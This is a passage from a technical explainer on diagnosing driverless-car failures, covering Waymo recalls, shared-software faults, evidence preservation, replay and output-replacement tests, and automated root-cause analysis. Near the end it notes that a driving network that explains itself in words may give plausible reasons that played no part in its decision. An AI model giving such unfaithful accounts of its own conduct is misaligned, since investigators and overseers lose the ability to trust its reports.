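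Correcting an error can also cause trouble when other parts of the system have adapted to it. Suppose a detector places parked cars 30 centimetres too far into the lane. Engineers notice that the driverless car leaves too much room, so they set the planner to pass 1 metre from the reported edge, which leaves a real gap of 1.3 metres. A new detector then places the parked cars correctly. The planner still leaves 1 metre from the reported edge, so the car now passes 30 centimetres closer. A planner that learns from the old detector's output could make the same adjustment without any engineer knowing.

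### The school bus recall

Waymo had a regression of this kind in 2025, when a change to one part of its software disrupted a feature that had worked before. The company described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed for a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo designs its cars to move out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, this design caused the problem with stopped school buses only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the school bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

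The fault Waymo named was therefore in prediction. The cars were already responding to the bus, so they had evidently detected it and its signals, and training the detector on more pictures of school buses would not have solved the problem.

Waymo changed the decision that follows the prediction, so the software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. That makes sense, because no prediction method is always right, and the car should stay stopped even when the prediction is wrong. Waymo did not say whether it had also changed the prediction method again.

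| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September | Police or school authorities issue the first of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
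| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events, find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the fix ahead of the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | After validation, Waymo updates all the affected cars in stages |
| 14 November | A car receives the last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally |

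Waymo's own monitoring found the 22 September case, which had not led to a citation. Waymo still took 38 days from that case to decide to send out a fix, and a total of 56 days to get it to every car. The recall came after the repair, so it put the fault on the public record but did not change any car's software.

Waymo left the form's "cause" field blank and did not explain in its account why testing missed the regression. The tests may have ended too soon. Both releases would pass a test scene that ends once the car has stopped for the bus.

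No car hit anyone because of this fault. Waymo said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability reduces the danger, but a child who steps out from behind a bus may come into view too late for any car to stop.

The recalled software does not account for every school bus incident. Waymo had already updated all the affected vehicles by January 2026, when the Austin car drove past a bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

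### One fault in 3,000 cars

When several failures have one shared origin, engineers call them a common-cause failure. Take an invented fault that a car meets once in a million miles. One car driving 100 miles a day would meet it about once in 27 years. A fleet of 3,000 such cars drives 300,000 miles a day, so it meets the fault about every three days:

1,000,000 / (3,000 × 100) ≈ 3.3 days

The same arithmetic limits what a company can learn by trying a release on a few cars first. The table uses the same invented fault and assumes independent encounters.

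| Share of the fleet with the new release | Miles driven per day | Average wait for the first encounter | Chance of an encounter within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 333 days | 2% |
| 10% | 30,000 | 33 days | 19% |
| 100% | 300,000 | 3.3 days | 88% |

A staged release can catch a fault that appears every few thousand miles, but it will probably miss one this rare. Waymo's August release took nearly four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known failure came about a week later. This single case could be chance, but it is consistent with a staged release missing a rare fault.

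Regulators can use the same reasoning. When NHTSA opened its investigation into Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025, it concluded that other incidents like the one it knew about were very likely, because the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet drove roughly 17 million miles between mid-September and mid-November. It received twelve citations in that time, or about one every 1.4 million miles. The fault must have appeared more often than that, since the first known case led to no citation.

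Shared software also makes failures cluster. Suppose ten human drivers reach the same confusing lane closure, and each independently has a 10% chance of misreading it. On average, one of them will misread it, and the chance that all ten do is 1 in 10 billion. If ten driverless cars run the same software, and that software has a 10% chance of misreading the closure, the average is still one error, but there is a 10% chance that all ten cars misread it.

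Real fleets have come close to this. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix five times on 19 April 2026. On 18 May, seven of its cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones.

An even clearer case involved only two Waymo cars, in Phoenix in December 2023. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup at an angle and partly in the next lane. Waymo's software mispredicted how the pickup would move, and one car hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later the second car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo called the arrangement "exceptionally rare", which is probably true, but once one car has failed on an unusual object, others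 with the same software are likely to fail on it too.

The number of cars that share a fault has grown with the fleet. The towed-pickup recall covered 444 vehicles in February 2024, and a recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, which was Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

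The table compares five recalls by the stage that Waymo blamed.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Where Waymo placed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a towed pickup | Prediction |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Perception and the map |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on after stopping for school buses | Prediction and the response to it |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop | The response to a detected hazard |
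| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Recognition, wrong priorities or both |

Waymo said recognition was at least part of the cause in only two of the five cases. The sample is small and the accounts are the company's own, but they suggest that an investigator should not assume the detector is to blame.

Shared software also spreads repairs quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flood recall, which followed an incident on 20 April when an empty car entered a flooded road in San Antonio. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day. NHTSA (2026) confirms that all 3,791 affected cars had this interim update by the end of that day, although the permanent remedy was still in development. But an urgent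 fix is also a new release, with less time for testing, so it can break something that worked before.

### Faults in timing and hardware

Some recognition errors begin in a car's clocks, sensors or chips. There is less public evidence on these errors than on the recalls. In *Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles*, Sanghi (2026) draws on his work as an engineer at several self-driving companies but gives no measurements. He describes systems that look stable when engineers replay recorded sensor data through the software, but then brake late in their first week on a real vehicle.

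One cause is a computer that falls behind when it is busy. In an invented example, a computer normally takes 50 milliseconds to process a frame, but one frame in 1,000 takes 400. At ten frames a second, a slow frame comes about every 100 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, the car travels about 1.5 metres during a normal frame and nearly 12 metres during a slow one, yet the average processing time is still just over 50 milliseconds. The slow frames are also likely to come at bad moments because, as Sanghi points out, dense traffic, bursts of sensor data, logging and recovery tasks all compete for the same computer. A delay in one stage then leaves the next stage working with an old description of the road.

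Mismatched clocks cause a similar problem. If the camera's clock is 50 milliseconds behind the lidar's, a car crossing the junction at 15 metres per second will appear in two places 75 centimetres apart. The software may report two cars, or one in the wrong place. A parked car would show no error, so a test with stationary objects would miss the fault.

Sensors can also move. Vibration, heat and repairs gradually shift them, while the software still uses the angles that engineers measured when they set the car up. The sideways error is:

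distance × tan(angle)

A camera that has turned by half a degree places an object 10 metres away about 9 centimetres to one side, which hardly matters. At 80 metres the error is 70 centimetres, enough to make a parked car appear to be in the driving lane. Sanghi considers this kind of fault dangerous because the output still looks plausible. Alignment errors grow with an object's distance and clock errors grow with its speed, so the pattern of errors can help to tell the two faults apart.

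Replaying a recorded drive can hide timing faults. Replay keeps the order of events, but Sanghi says simulations usually have cleaner timing than a real vehicle. On a faster computer, a frame that arrived late on the road may arrive on time, and the software may brake when it should. To test for late processing, engineers need to run the software on the same type of computer the car uses, under full load.

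The driving software can also have wrong information about the vehicle's state or lose its connection to the controls. Sanghi describes how a vehicle recovering from a fault can reject commands while the software still treats it as ready. In the 2025 field test of the Volkswagen van, a lost connection between the computer and the vehicle's controls caused 3 of the 30 takeovers.

A chip can fail without crashing the computer. Radiation, heat or ageing may change a stored bit, and the effect depends on which bit it is. If a parameter of 0.5 is stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its least significant bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into a number with 39 digits.

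Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, tested what such errors do to YOLOP, a research model that detects objects, lane lines and the drivable part of the road in a single pass. He altered its parameters in five patterns, from a single point to a whole row or a spread of cracks like shattered glass, and compared the results with those of the undamaged model. Each pattern had 204,000 possible configurations. He tested 385 for each, which is the usual sample size for estimating a failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence:

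1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

The row and shattered-glass patterns caused much larger errors than single points. Lane lines were affected most, and the confidence scores for detected objects were affected less. A monitor that uses only those scores could therefore miss a damaged chip while the car follows a lane that isn't there.

Munir's main tests added random noise to the parameters, which only approximates a real hardware fault. They show what kind of damage to look for in one model but don't measure how often chips fail in cars. Engineers can use memory that corrects single-bit errors, and the car can regularly compute a checksum of the parameters, a short number that changes if any of them does. A damaged chip normally affects only one car, so if the same error appears in several cars on the same day, shared software or a shared map is a more likely cause.

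### Stale maps and late messages

A map error reaches every car that uses the map, but it may do harm only when something else goes wrong too. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over slowly in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
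- Perception gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

A correct map or a higher damage score could have prevented the crash. Waymo updated both the software and the map in all 672 affected cars by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. If an investigator had stopped after finding the missing road edge, the low damage score could have contributed to another crash at the next gap in the map.

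Maps also go out of date, so a map that was correct in the morning can direct a car onto a freeway ramp that workers closed in the afternoon. The car then has to recognise the signs and cones, which several of Waymo's cars failed to do in April and May 2026. Waymo's repair therefore improved both recognition and advance information about planned works, and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

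In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after more of them entered construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States and issued another recall while it was still working on a remedy. It said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

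How recent a message has to be depends on what it reports. A report of a closed road is usually still useful after 30 seconds, but the reported position of a cyclist moving at 6 metres per second is wrong by 3 metres after half a second. If the message includes the time of the observation, the receiving car can estimate where the cyclist is now, but the estimate will be wrong if the cyclist has turned or braked.

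Driverless taxis already receive maps, software and remote answers over the network, but live sharing of detected objects between cars, or between cars and roadside sensors, is still mostly limited to research and trials. Sharing could let a car detect a child hidden behind a bus, but one car's false detection could also make several others brake. The receiving car would need data on the age of each report and the sensor it came from. Otherwise, it might count one mistake, passed on by three cars, as three independent observations.

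### How much does the car do alone?

Some social researchers argue that autonomy belongs to a network rather than to the car, and that this network includes the sensors and software, the people who label images, the maps, the remote staff and the streets. A machine's ability to drive itself therefore depends partly on where it drives. The researchers point out that driverless airport shuttles get by with much simpler technology because their surroundings are controlled and predictable.

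One way to test this claim is to take away parts of the network and look at what the car can still do.

| What the car loses | What it can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Its mobile connection | Detect objects, steer, brake and look for a place to pull over | Get remote answers or new map data |
| Remote staff | Drive through the scenes that its software can handle | Get help with the others |
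| Map updates | Drive with its last map | Learn of a new closure before reaching it |
| New training | Drive as well as it did yesterday | Learn from its mistakes |

In every row, the car keeps control from one second to the next. In Austin, the car stopped for the school bus without help and, judging by the facts in the NTSB's preliminary report, did better before it queried the network than after. So the claim is wrong if it means the car cannot act without the network.

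The claim would also apply to human drivers, who learn from instructors and depend on signs, lane markings and other people's good behaviour. If that dependence ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous, yet few people would say that the network is driving their cars.

The claim is much stronger when it is about where a car's behaviour comes from and who can change it. In the autumn of 2025, cars drove past school buses because of a decision engineers had made months earlier. In November 2026, Waymo took all its cars off US freeways at once. No company or regulator can change the habits of several thousand human drivers with one decision, for better or worse.

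Some of these researchers also argue that cities will have to change before driverless cars can spread, for example by giving them separate lanes. That prediction has not held up well so far. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that Waymo runs commercial services in 11 US markets, and quotes the company as providing over half a million trips a week. It does this largely on streets built for human drivers, but it chooses where and when its cars may drive, and has had to keep them away from flood-prone roads and freeways. Its success therefore does not show that the cars can cope with every street as it is.

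## Finding the cause of a single failure

An investigator often starts with only a time, a place and an account of what one car did. The investigator first preserves the records, then establishes which software the car was running, aligns the clocks and replays the recording. The last step is to replace one stage's output with the correct one and see whether the outcome changes. The order is fixed, and an early mistake can invalidate all the later steps.

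### Preserving the records

The car's records are the most urgent to collect because the car overwrites them. Suppose a car records one gigabyte of sensor data a second and has room for 2,000 gigabytes (invented figures). It will start replacing old data after about 33 minutes. A car usually saves the data from the minutes around a crash, but it may save nothing when it drives past a school bus without hitting anything. If the school complains that afternoon, the raw data may already be gone.

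| Who holds the records | What to preserve | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The car | Raw sensor data, object lists, planned paths, braking and steering commands | New recordings overwrite it, or the car keeps only compressed video or a few frames |
| The company's servers | Uploaded recordings and the exact software, models and map | Staff delete old releases, or an upload breaks off halfway |
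| The remote centre | The question, the images on the agent's screen, the answer and the time of each | The system stores the answer but not the images |
| Other organisations | Phone network logs, traffic signal records, video from police and school buses | Each organisation deletes records on its own schedule |

A distant pedestrian may be only a few pixels wide, and video compression can smooth those pixels away. The investigator then can't tell whether the detector missed a visible person or never received a usable image.

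Several firms may hold records of different parts of the same event. A taxi company can use one firm's lidar, another's phone network and a contractor's remote staff. If a remote agent's answer never reached the car, the contractor's log and the car's log may show that it was sent but not received, without showing where it was lost.

The safest course is to take the car off the road at once, copy its storage before anyone restarts it, and compute a checksum of the copy so that later changes can be detected. Requests to anyone else who holds records need to be in writing and name each item, because a request for "all crash data" lets the recipient decide what to include.

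### When the company holds the evidence

Outsiders usually have to get the records from the company they are investigating. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. It published both reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic, which is reasonable after a minor side impact, but in this case it should have stayed where it was.

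Cruise had video of the whole event. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had tried to play it in meetings with officials but had not mentioned the dragging aloud, and that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the full video. The California DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Cruise's first written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

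It was more useful to ask why the car moved again after hitting the woman thrown in front of it than why it didn't avoid her, which may have been nearly impossible. An investigator who had only the first part of the video would not have seen the car move again and would have studied the wrong failure.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed what had happened to the car's crash data. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs presented evidence that the car had sent a package of video and sensor records to Tesla within minutes, then deleted its own copy. Tesla had long said it could not find the package. The plaintiffs' specialist recovered data from the car's computer, including signs that Tesla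 had received the upload. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

In August 2025, the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. The verdict doesn't settle whether Tesla lost the data on purpose. The recovery of the data shows why it is worth copying a car's storage even after files have been deleted. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and the contents stay until something overwrites them. Just switching the computer back on could destroy them.

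### Fixing the versions and aligning the clocks

The investigator next needs the exact software, models, map and settings that the car was using, rather than the newest versions. For example, Waymo changed its maps on the day of the San Antonio flood incident, so an engineer who tried to reproduce the event the next day with the current map might have found that the car never took that road. Comparing checksums of the files is safer than relying on the name of a release, because two cars can run the same release with different settings.

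The investigator has to combine records from different machines, whose clocks may disagree. Even the 50-millisecond error described earlier shifts the recorded position of a car crossing at 15 metres per second by 0.75 metres. Clocks in different organisations can disagree by whole seconds, which may reverse the order of events. For example, a school bus's recorder might show its stop arm coming out at 7:55:10, while the car's log shows the car moving off at 7:55:08. The car appears to have left before it had to stop. But if the bus's clock is three seconds fast, the arm came out at 7:55:07 and the car broke the law. The investigator can find the error by comparing the times both recordings give for the same event, such as a third vehicle passing the front of the bus.

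Messages between the car and the remote centre offer another way to compare clocks. Suppose the two logs contain these invented times:

| Event | Clock | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| t₁: car sends a question | Car | 10.000 |
| t₂: centre receives it | Centre | 10.450 |
| t₃: centre sends the answer | Centre | 14.450 |
| t₄: car receives it | Car | 14.300 |

The answer seems to arrive before it was sent, so the clocks must disagree. If messages take equally long in both directions, the centre's clock is ahead by:

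[(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2 = (0.450 + 0.150) / 2 = 0.3 seconds

If the delays were equal, each message took 0.15 seconds. But they may not have been. Motional's messages typically take 220 milliseconds longer to reach the agent than to come back, and a difference that large would make the result wrong by 110 milliseconds. The four times give only the total delay, so an investigator can't tell from them alone whether a slow connection gave the agent an old picture. That would require a clock that both sides share, such as satellite time.

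### Replaying the drive

With the right versions and times, engineers can run the recorded sensor data through the software again. They should first check that the replay reproduces the failure, by comparing its object lists and planned paths with those the car saved on the day. A mismatch can have several causes:

- The replay starts too late. Uber's system in Tempe had been tracking the pedestrian for more than five seconds, so a replay of only the last two would give the tracker a different history.
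- The images went through compression before storage, so the detector receives slightly different pixels.
- The test computer is faster than the car's, which can hide the timing faults described earlier.
- A processor that does many sums at once may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The change is tiny, but it can move a score from 0.4999 to 0.5001 and across a threshold.

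Because of such differences, one replay is not enough. Suppose the failure appears in only 3 of 20 replays of the unchanged software (an invented result). If the engineers then correct something and run one clean replay, they have learned almost nothing, since an unchanged replay would be clean 85% of the time. Twenty clean replays in a row would be much better evidence, because the chance of getting them without a real improvement is about 4%:

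0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04

This assumes the failure rate is exactly 15%, but 20 replays give only a rough estimate. A failure that never reappears suggests that the cause is something the replay left out, such as an overloaded computer.

Even a perfect replay can't show how the scene would have changed if the car had acted differently. If the corrected software brakes a second earlier, the next recorded image still shows the view from a car that did not brake. The replay can show that the software would have decided to brake, but engineers need a calculation or a simulation to work out whether the car would have stopped. They also have to assume what everyone else would have done, as Volvo did when it simulated 20 versions of the Tempe pedestrian's movement.

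### Replacing one stage's output

A replay shows what each stage produced, but a wrong output isn't necessarily a cause of the crash. A car may label a parked van as a truck seconds before hitting a cyclist, and the label may have made no difference. To find out, engineers replace one stage's output with the correct one, leave the rest of the software alone and check whether the crash still happens.

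In the following invented case, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour) towards a person kneeling beside a broken bicycle. The sensors record enough to detect the person from 50 metres away, but the detector first reports them at 30 metres. The planner has a rule that it must wait one second before braking for a new object, to avoid braking for false detections. During that second, the car covers 15 metres. It then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which means it needs this distance to stop:

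15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19 metres

| What the engineers correct | Distance left when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 m | Hits the person at 15 mph |
| The late detection | 35 m | Stops 16 m short |
| The planner's waiting rule | 30 m | Stops 11 m short |
| Both | 50 m | Stops 31 m short |

Correcting either the late detection or the waiting rule prevents the crash, so the perception and planning teams can each truthfully say that it would not have happened without the other's fault. Both faults were necessary for the crash, and a report that names only one is incomplete.

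The company still has to decide which fault to repair, and that depends on things the test doesn't measure. Removing the wait could make the car brake for objects that aren't there. Improving the detector might take months and help only with people kneeling beside bicycles. A court might care more about which team departed from its own specification. These are sensible reasons for choosing one fault over the other, but they don't make the other any less of a cause.

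The cause is harder to find when either fault alone is enough to cause the crash. Suppose the detector reports the person at only 18 metres and the planner waits 2.2 seconds, during which the car covers 33 metres. If only the detection is corrected, the car starts braking 17 metres away, and if only the planner's rule is corrected, it starts 18 metres away. Both distances are too short, so the car hits the person unless both faults are corrected. An engineer who tests one correction at a time and records only "crash" or "no crash" would conclude that neither team's fault caused the crash.

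Measuring the speed of impact would have revealed both faults. The car hits the person at 34 miles per hour with both faults, at about 10 with the detection corrected and at about 7 with the rule corrected. Engineers should therefore record how bad the outcome was and test corrections in combination. Testing every combination soon becomes a lot of work, because six stages give 63 combinations of one or more corrections.

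The "correct" output that engineers give the planner should include only what the sensors could have detected. If a parked van hid the person until the car was 40 metres away, adding a detection at 50 metres would lead engineers to blame perception for missing someone no sensor could have detected.

Statistics from other failures can help investigators choose what to test first. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) models how conditions combine to make an object detector fail. In this model, when the detector fails, there is a 59% probability that the object was partly or fully hidden and a 46% probability that the weather was bad. The figures add up to more than 100% because both conditions can be present at once. Investigators might therefore check for a hidden object first, but the figures can't identify the cause of a single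 failure, and the weather figure doesn't apply if the day was dry and clear.

### Automating the search

*Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, presented at a security conference in 2025, describes a way to automate the replacement test and applies it to the modules within perception. In the fullest version of Autoware tested, ten modules turn camera and lidar data into tracked objects. One branch uses a neural network to find objects in the lidar points, another groups nearby points into clusters, and a third uses the camera. Other modules then merge the branches.

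The method records what every module outputs and compares it with what was really there. It marks four kinds of error: a missing object, an object that doesn't exist, a wrong label, and a wrong position, speed or size. Many modules will show errors only because they received bad data from an earlier one. To separate these from the real sources, the method makes corrections and runs the system again:

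1. It starts where branches merge and corrects the output of the branch with the fewest earlier modules.
2. If the merged result becomes correct, it keeps that branch for closer study and drops the others. If the result stays wrong, it drops that branch, keeps the others and suspects the merging module too.
3. Along a single branch, it corrects the first half of the modules. If the failure remains, the second half must contain a fault.
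4. It then checks the first half separately, at that half's own end point, because a fault further along can hide one that comes earlier.

The last step is meant for cases like the harder one above, where each fault is enough to cause the failure by itself. This step is also the main difference from AID, an older method that assumes a single cause. DVCA, also an earlier method, uses a similar search by halves but stops once it finds one explanation. A fourth method, RCD, ranks the likely causes.

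Wang and colleagues tested all four in a driving simulator. They took seven groups of real faults from problems that developers had reported to the Autoware project, and they created others by deliberately corrupting a module's output. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, precision is the share of blamed modules that were at fault, and recall is the share of faulty modules that the method found.

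| Method | Real faults | One fault added | Two faults added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional root cause analysis | 95.4% | 96.7% | 88.6% |
| AID | 75.0% | 94.2% | 63.6% |
| DVCA | 67.2% | 91.2% | 57.3% |
| RCD | 47.2% | 87.1% | 59.6% |

All four methods did well when there was one fault. When there were two, AID and DVCA usually found only one of them, so their recall fell below 50%. The new method needed about three reruns and less than five minutes for an average real fault, which is fast enough for everyday use.

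The 95.4% comes from the most generous way of scoring. A failure can have several explanations, one for each branch that missed the object, and a method gets full marks for finding any one of them completely. When Wang and colleagues required every faulty module in every branch, the score fell to 78.3% for the camera-and-lidar design and 66.7% for a design with two lidar branches. An engineer can rely on the higher figure if one working repair is enough, but the lower ones measure how well the method finds everything that went wrong.

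Some of the faults were mundane. Autoware failed to report a truck partly because someone had set the maximum size for trucks too low, so a later module discarded it. In another case, the system missed a cyclist next to a car because the neural network didn't recognise the cyclist and the clustering branch merged the cyclist and the car into one object.

A failure that looks like an object recognition error can have a different cause. In one case, a car stopped at the bottom of an uphill ramp as if the ramp were an obstacle. Correcting the recognition modules didn't help, and the researchers then found that the planner was also receiving unfiltered laser points, which included the road surface.

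Wang and colleagues also drove a real car through a small residential area and recorded two failures. The car missed a pedestrian standing 13 metres ahead, close to a parked car, and a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. Correcting the modules that the method identified as faulty made both appear in the output. On Apollo, another free driving system, the method identified the faulty modules in all ten test cases, including four with faults that the researchers had added.

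The results from two failures on one car are encouraging but not much evidence. All seven groups of real faults were missed objects, so the results for other errors come from artificial faults. The method also needs the correct answer, which a simulator supplies automatically. For the road failures, the researchers relied on recorded logs and on people who had been there, but after most incidents no one has a list of what was in the street.

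The researchers say they have found no failure in Autoware that needed several faults together, and they leave such cases to future work. Their cyclist example makes this less clear, because the system missed the cyclist when two branches both failed, and correcting either one could have been enough. The invented crash with the late detection and the waiting rule is similar. In such cases the method can find a repair that works, but it may leave out one of the two faults.

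### Recognition or response

Two of Waymo's 2026 recalls show why the replacement test matters outside the laboratory. In the flood case, a car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the same defect to NHTSA, saying that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting such water.

That places the fault in the car's response, though perhaps not all of it. Perception may have reported "water, depth unknown" when a better estimate would have been "too deep to cross". If so, slowing down was a defensible reaction to poor information. Engineers could test this by giving the planner the correct depth. Waymo left the form's "cause" field blank. It also didn't describe the final remedy, so NHTSA told it to file an amended report. The remedy would be a useful clue to the cause, because a company normally repairs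 the part it believes is at fault.

The construction-zone recall covers 13 events. Waymo told NHTSA that in the six Phoenix events, its cars "did not recognize" the signs closing a ramp. In the seven San Francisco Bay Area events, cars drove between cones. Waymo says its software failed to recognize the construction zone, wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards, or both.

The fix depends on which explanation is right. If a car doesn't recognise cones as a closure, its perception needs to improve. More pictures of cones won't help a car that recognises them but swerves through to get away from a truck, because its priorities need to change. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May until it could identify the root causes. It had updated every driverless car by 29 June, but in the amended report it filed on 2 July it still didn't state which explanation fits which event. The cause may have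 differed among the seven cars.

The repair won't reveal the cause either. Waymo changed recognition, priorities and speed in the same update, so if the cars then behave better, nobody outside Waymo can tell which change was responsible. Official summaries can't replace the full report. NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), says only that the software may let a car enter a closed zone and keep driving at speed. Passengers can report what a car did, but they have no way of knowing whether it had recognised the cones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, for example, links to a video about a Bay Area couple who said their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police following.

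Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. Rivers reports that one followed eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo has attributed these incidents to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Its software may have labelled every police car correctly but failed to recognise that together they formed a roadblock.

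The other recall, which concerned police hand signals, is harder to classify. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Waymo's account, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, is that passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. If these secondhand accounts are right, the car recognised and obeyed the signal but did not retain it once the officer was hidden, whereas a human driver would know that it still applied.

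Waymo's original crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same event, but it would not have led anyone to that explanation. According to the report, police were directing traffic in Austin, and the Waymo car stopped, then moved off once the cross traffic had cleared. It was slowing for another car, which an officer had waved through, when the two collided. The report doesn't mention that the Waymo car had lost sight of an officer, so a reader would probably have taken the crash for an ordinary failure to give way. The public version also hides the exact day and the street, and its partial vehicle number matches 48 cars. The recall filing came more than six months after the crash on 8 May.

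The table suggests a replacement test for each of these failures. Waymo may well have run similar ones, but it hasn't published any.

| Failure | Correct information to give the planner | If the car then behaves well | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | The water is too deep to cross | Perception underestimated the danger | The planner's rule for floods is wrong |
| Construction zone | The lane beyond the cones is closed | The car had not recognised the closure | The planner put another hazard first |
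| Rolling roadblock | The police are holding traffic back | The car had not understood the scene | The planner has no suitable rule |
| Hidden officer | The signal to stop still applies | The car had dropped the signal | The planner gave the signal too little weight |

A planner that behaves well after a correction may still be partly at fault, as the crash with two faults showed. For example, a planner that drives too fast in heavy rain may depend on perfect information that no perception system could provide. The test can also point to a stage between perception and planning, such as prediction. Waymo's report to NHTSA on the 2025 school bus recall describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus and then moved off too early, so engineers would need to test the later stages as well as the detector.

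### When there is no list of objects

The replacement test requires an engineer to insert the correct answer into the system. In an end-to-end system, an engineer can't insert "person, 50 metres ahead" because the numbers inside the network are unlabelled and no single number represents that information.

Some developers offer a substitute: they train the network to produce a side output, such as a list of objects or a map of occupied space, along with the driving path. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has described outputs of this kind. If the side output misses a pedestrian, that is a useful clue. But the path may not depend on the side output, because the network can use the same internal numbers differently to produce each. If nothing later in the system reads the object list, correcting the list will not change the path. A test that corrects the list and checks whether the path changes would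 then clear perception every time, even when it was at fault.

Another substitute is an explanation in words. Wayve's LINGO-2, introduced in 2024, comments on its driving as it drives, for example by saying that it is slowing down for a pedestrian. Such comments are easy to read, but a network can learn to produce a plausible reason that played no part in its decision. A developer who wants investigators to trust the comments should show that they change when the real reason changes. If someone edits the pedestrian out of the video and the car still slows down and gives the same reason, investigators can't rely on the explanation.

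Editing the video is probably the best replacement for the missing test. Engineers can't correct what the network recognised, but they can make the object much easier to recognise and see whether the driving improves. In an invented example, a car's planned path leads towards a person in a dark coat in all 20 replays. When engineers recolour the coat bright orange, the path stops short of the person in 19 of 20. The network can evidently respond correctly to a person in that position, so it probably failed to recognise this one. If the path still led towards the person after the change, the fault would more likely be in the response, although the network might also be failing to recognise people for a reason unrelated to colour.

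As with any edited image, the network may react to traces of the editing. Engineers can test for this by making an edit of the same size somewhere harmless, such as on a wall, and checking whether the path stays the same.

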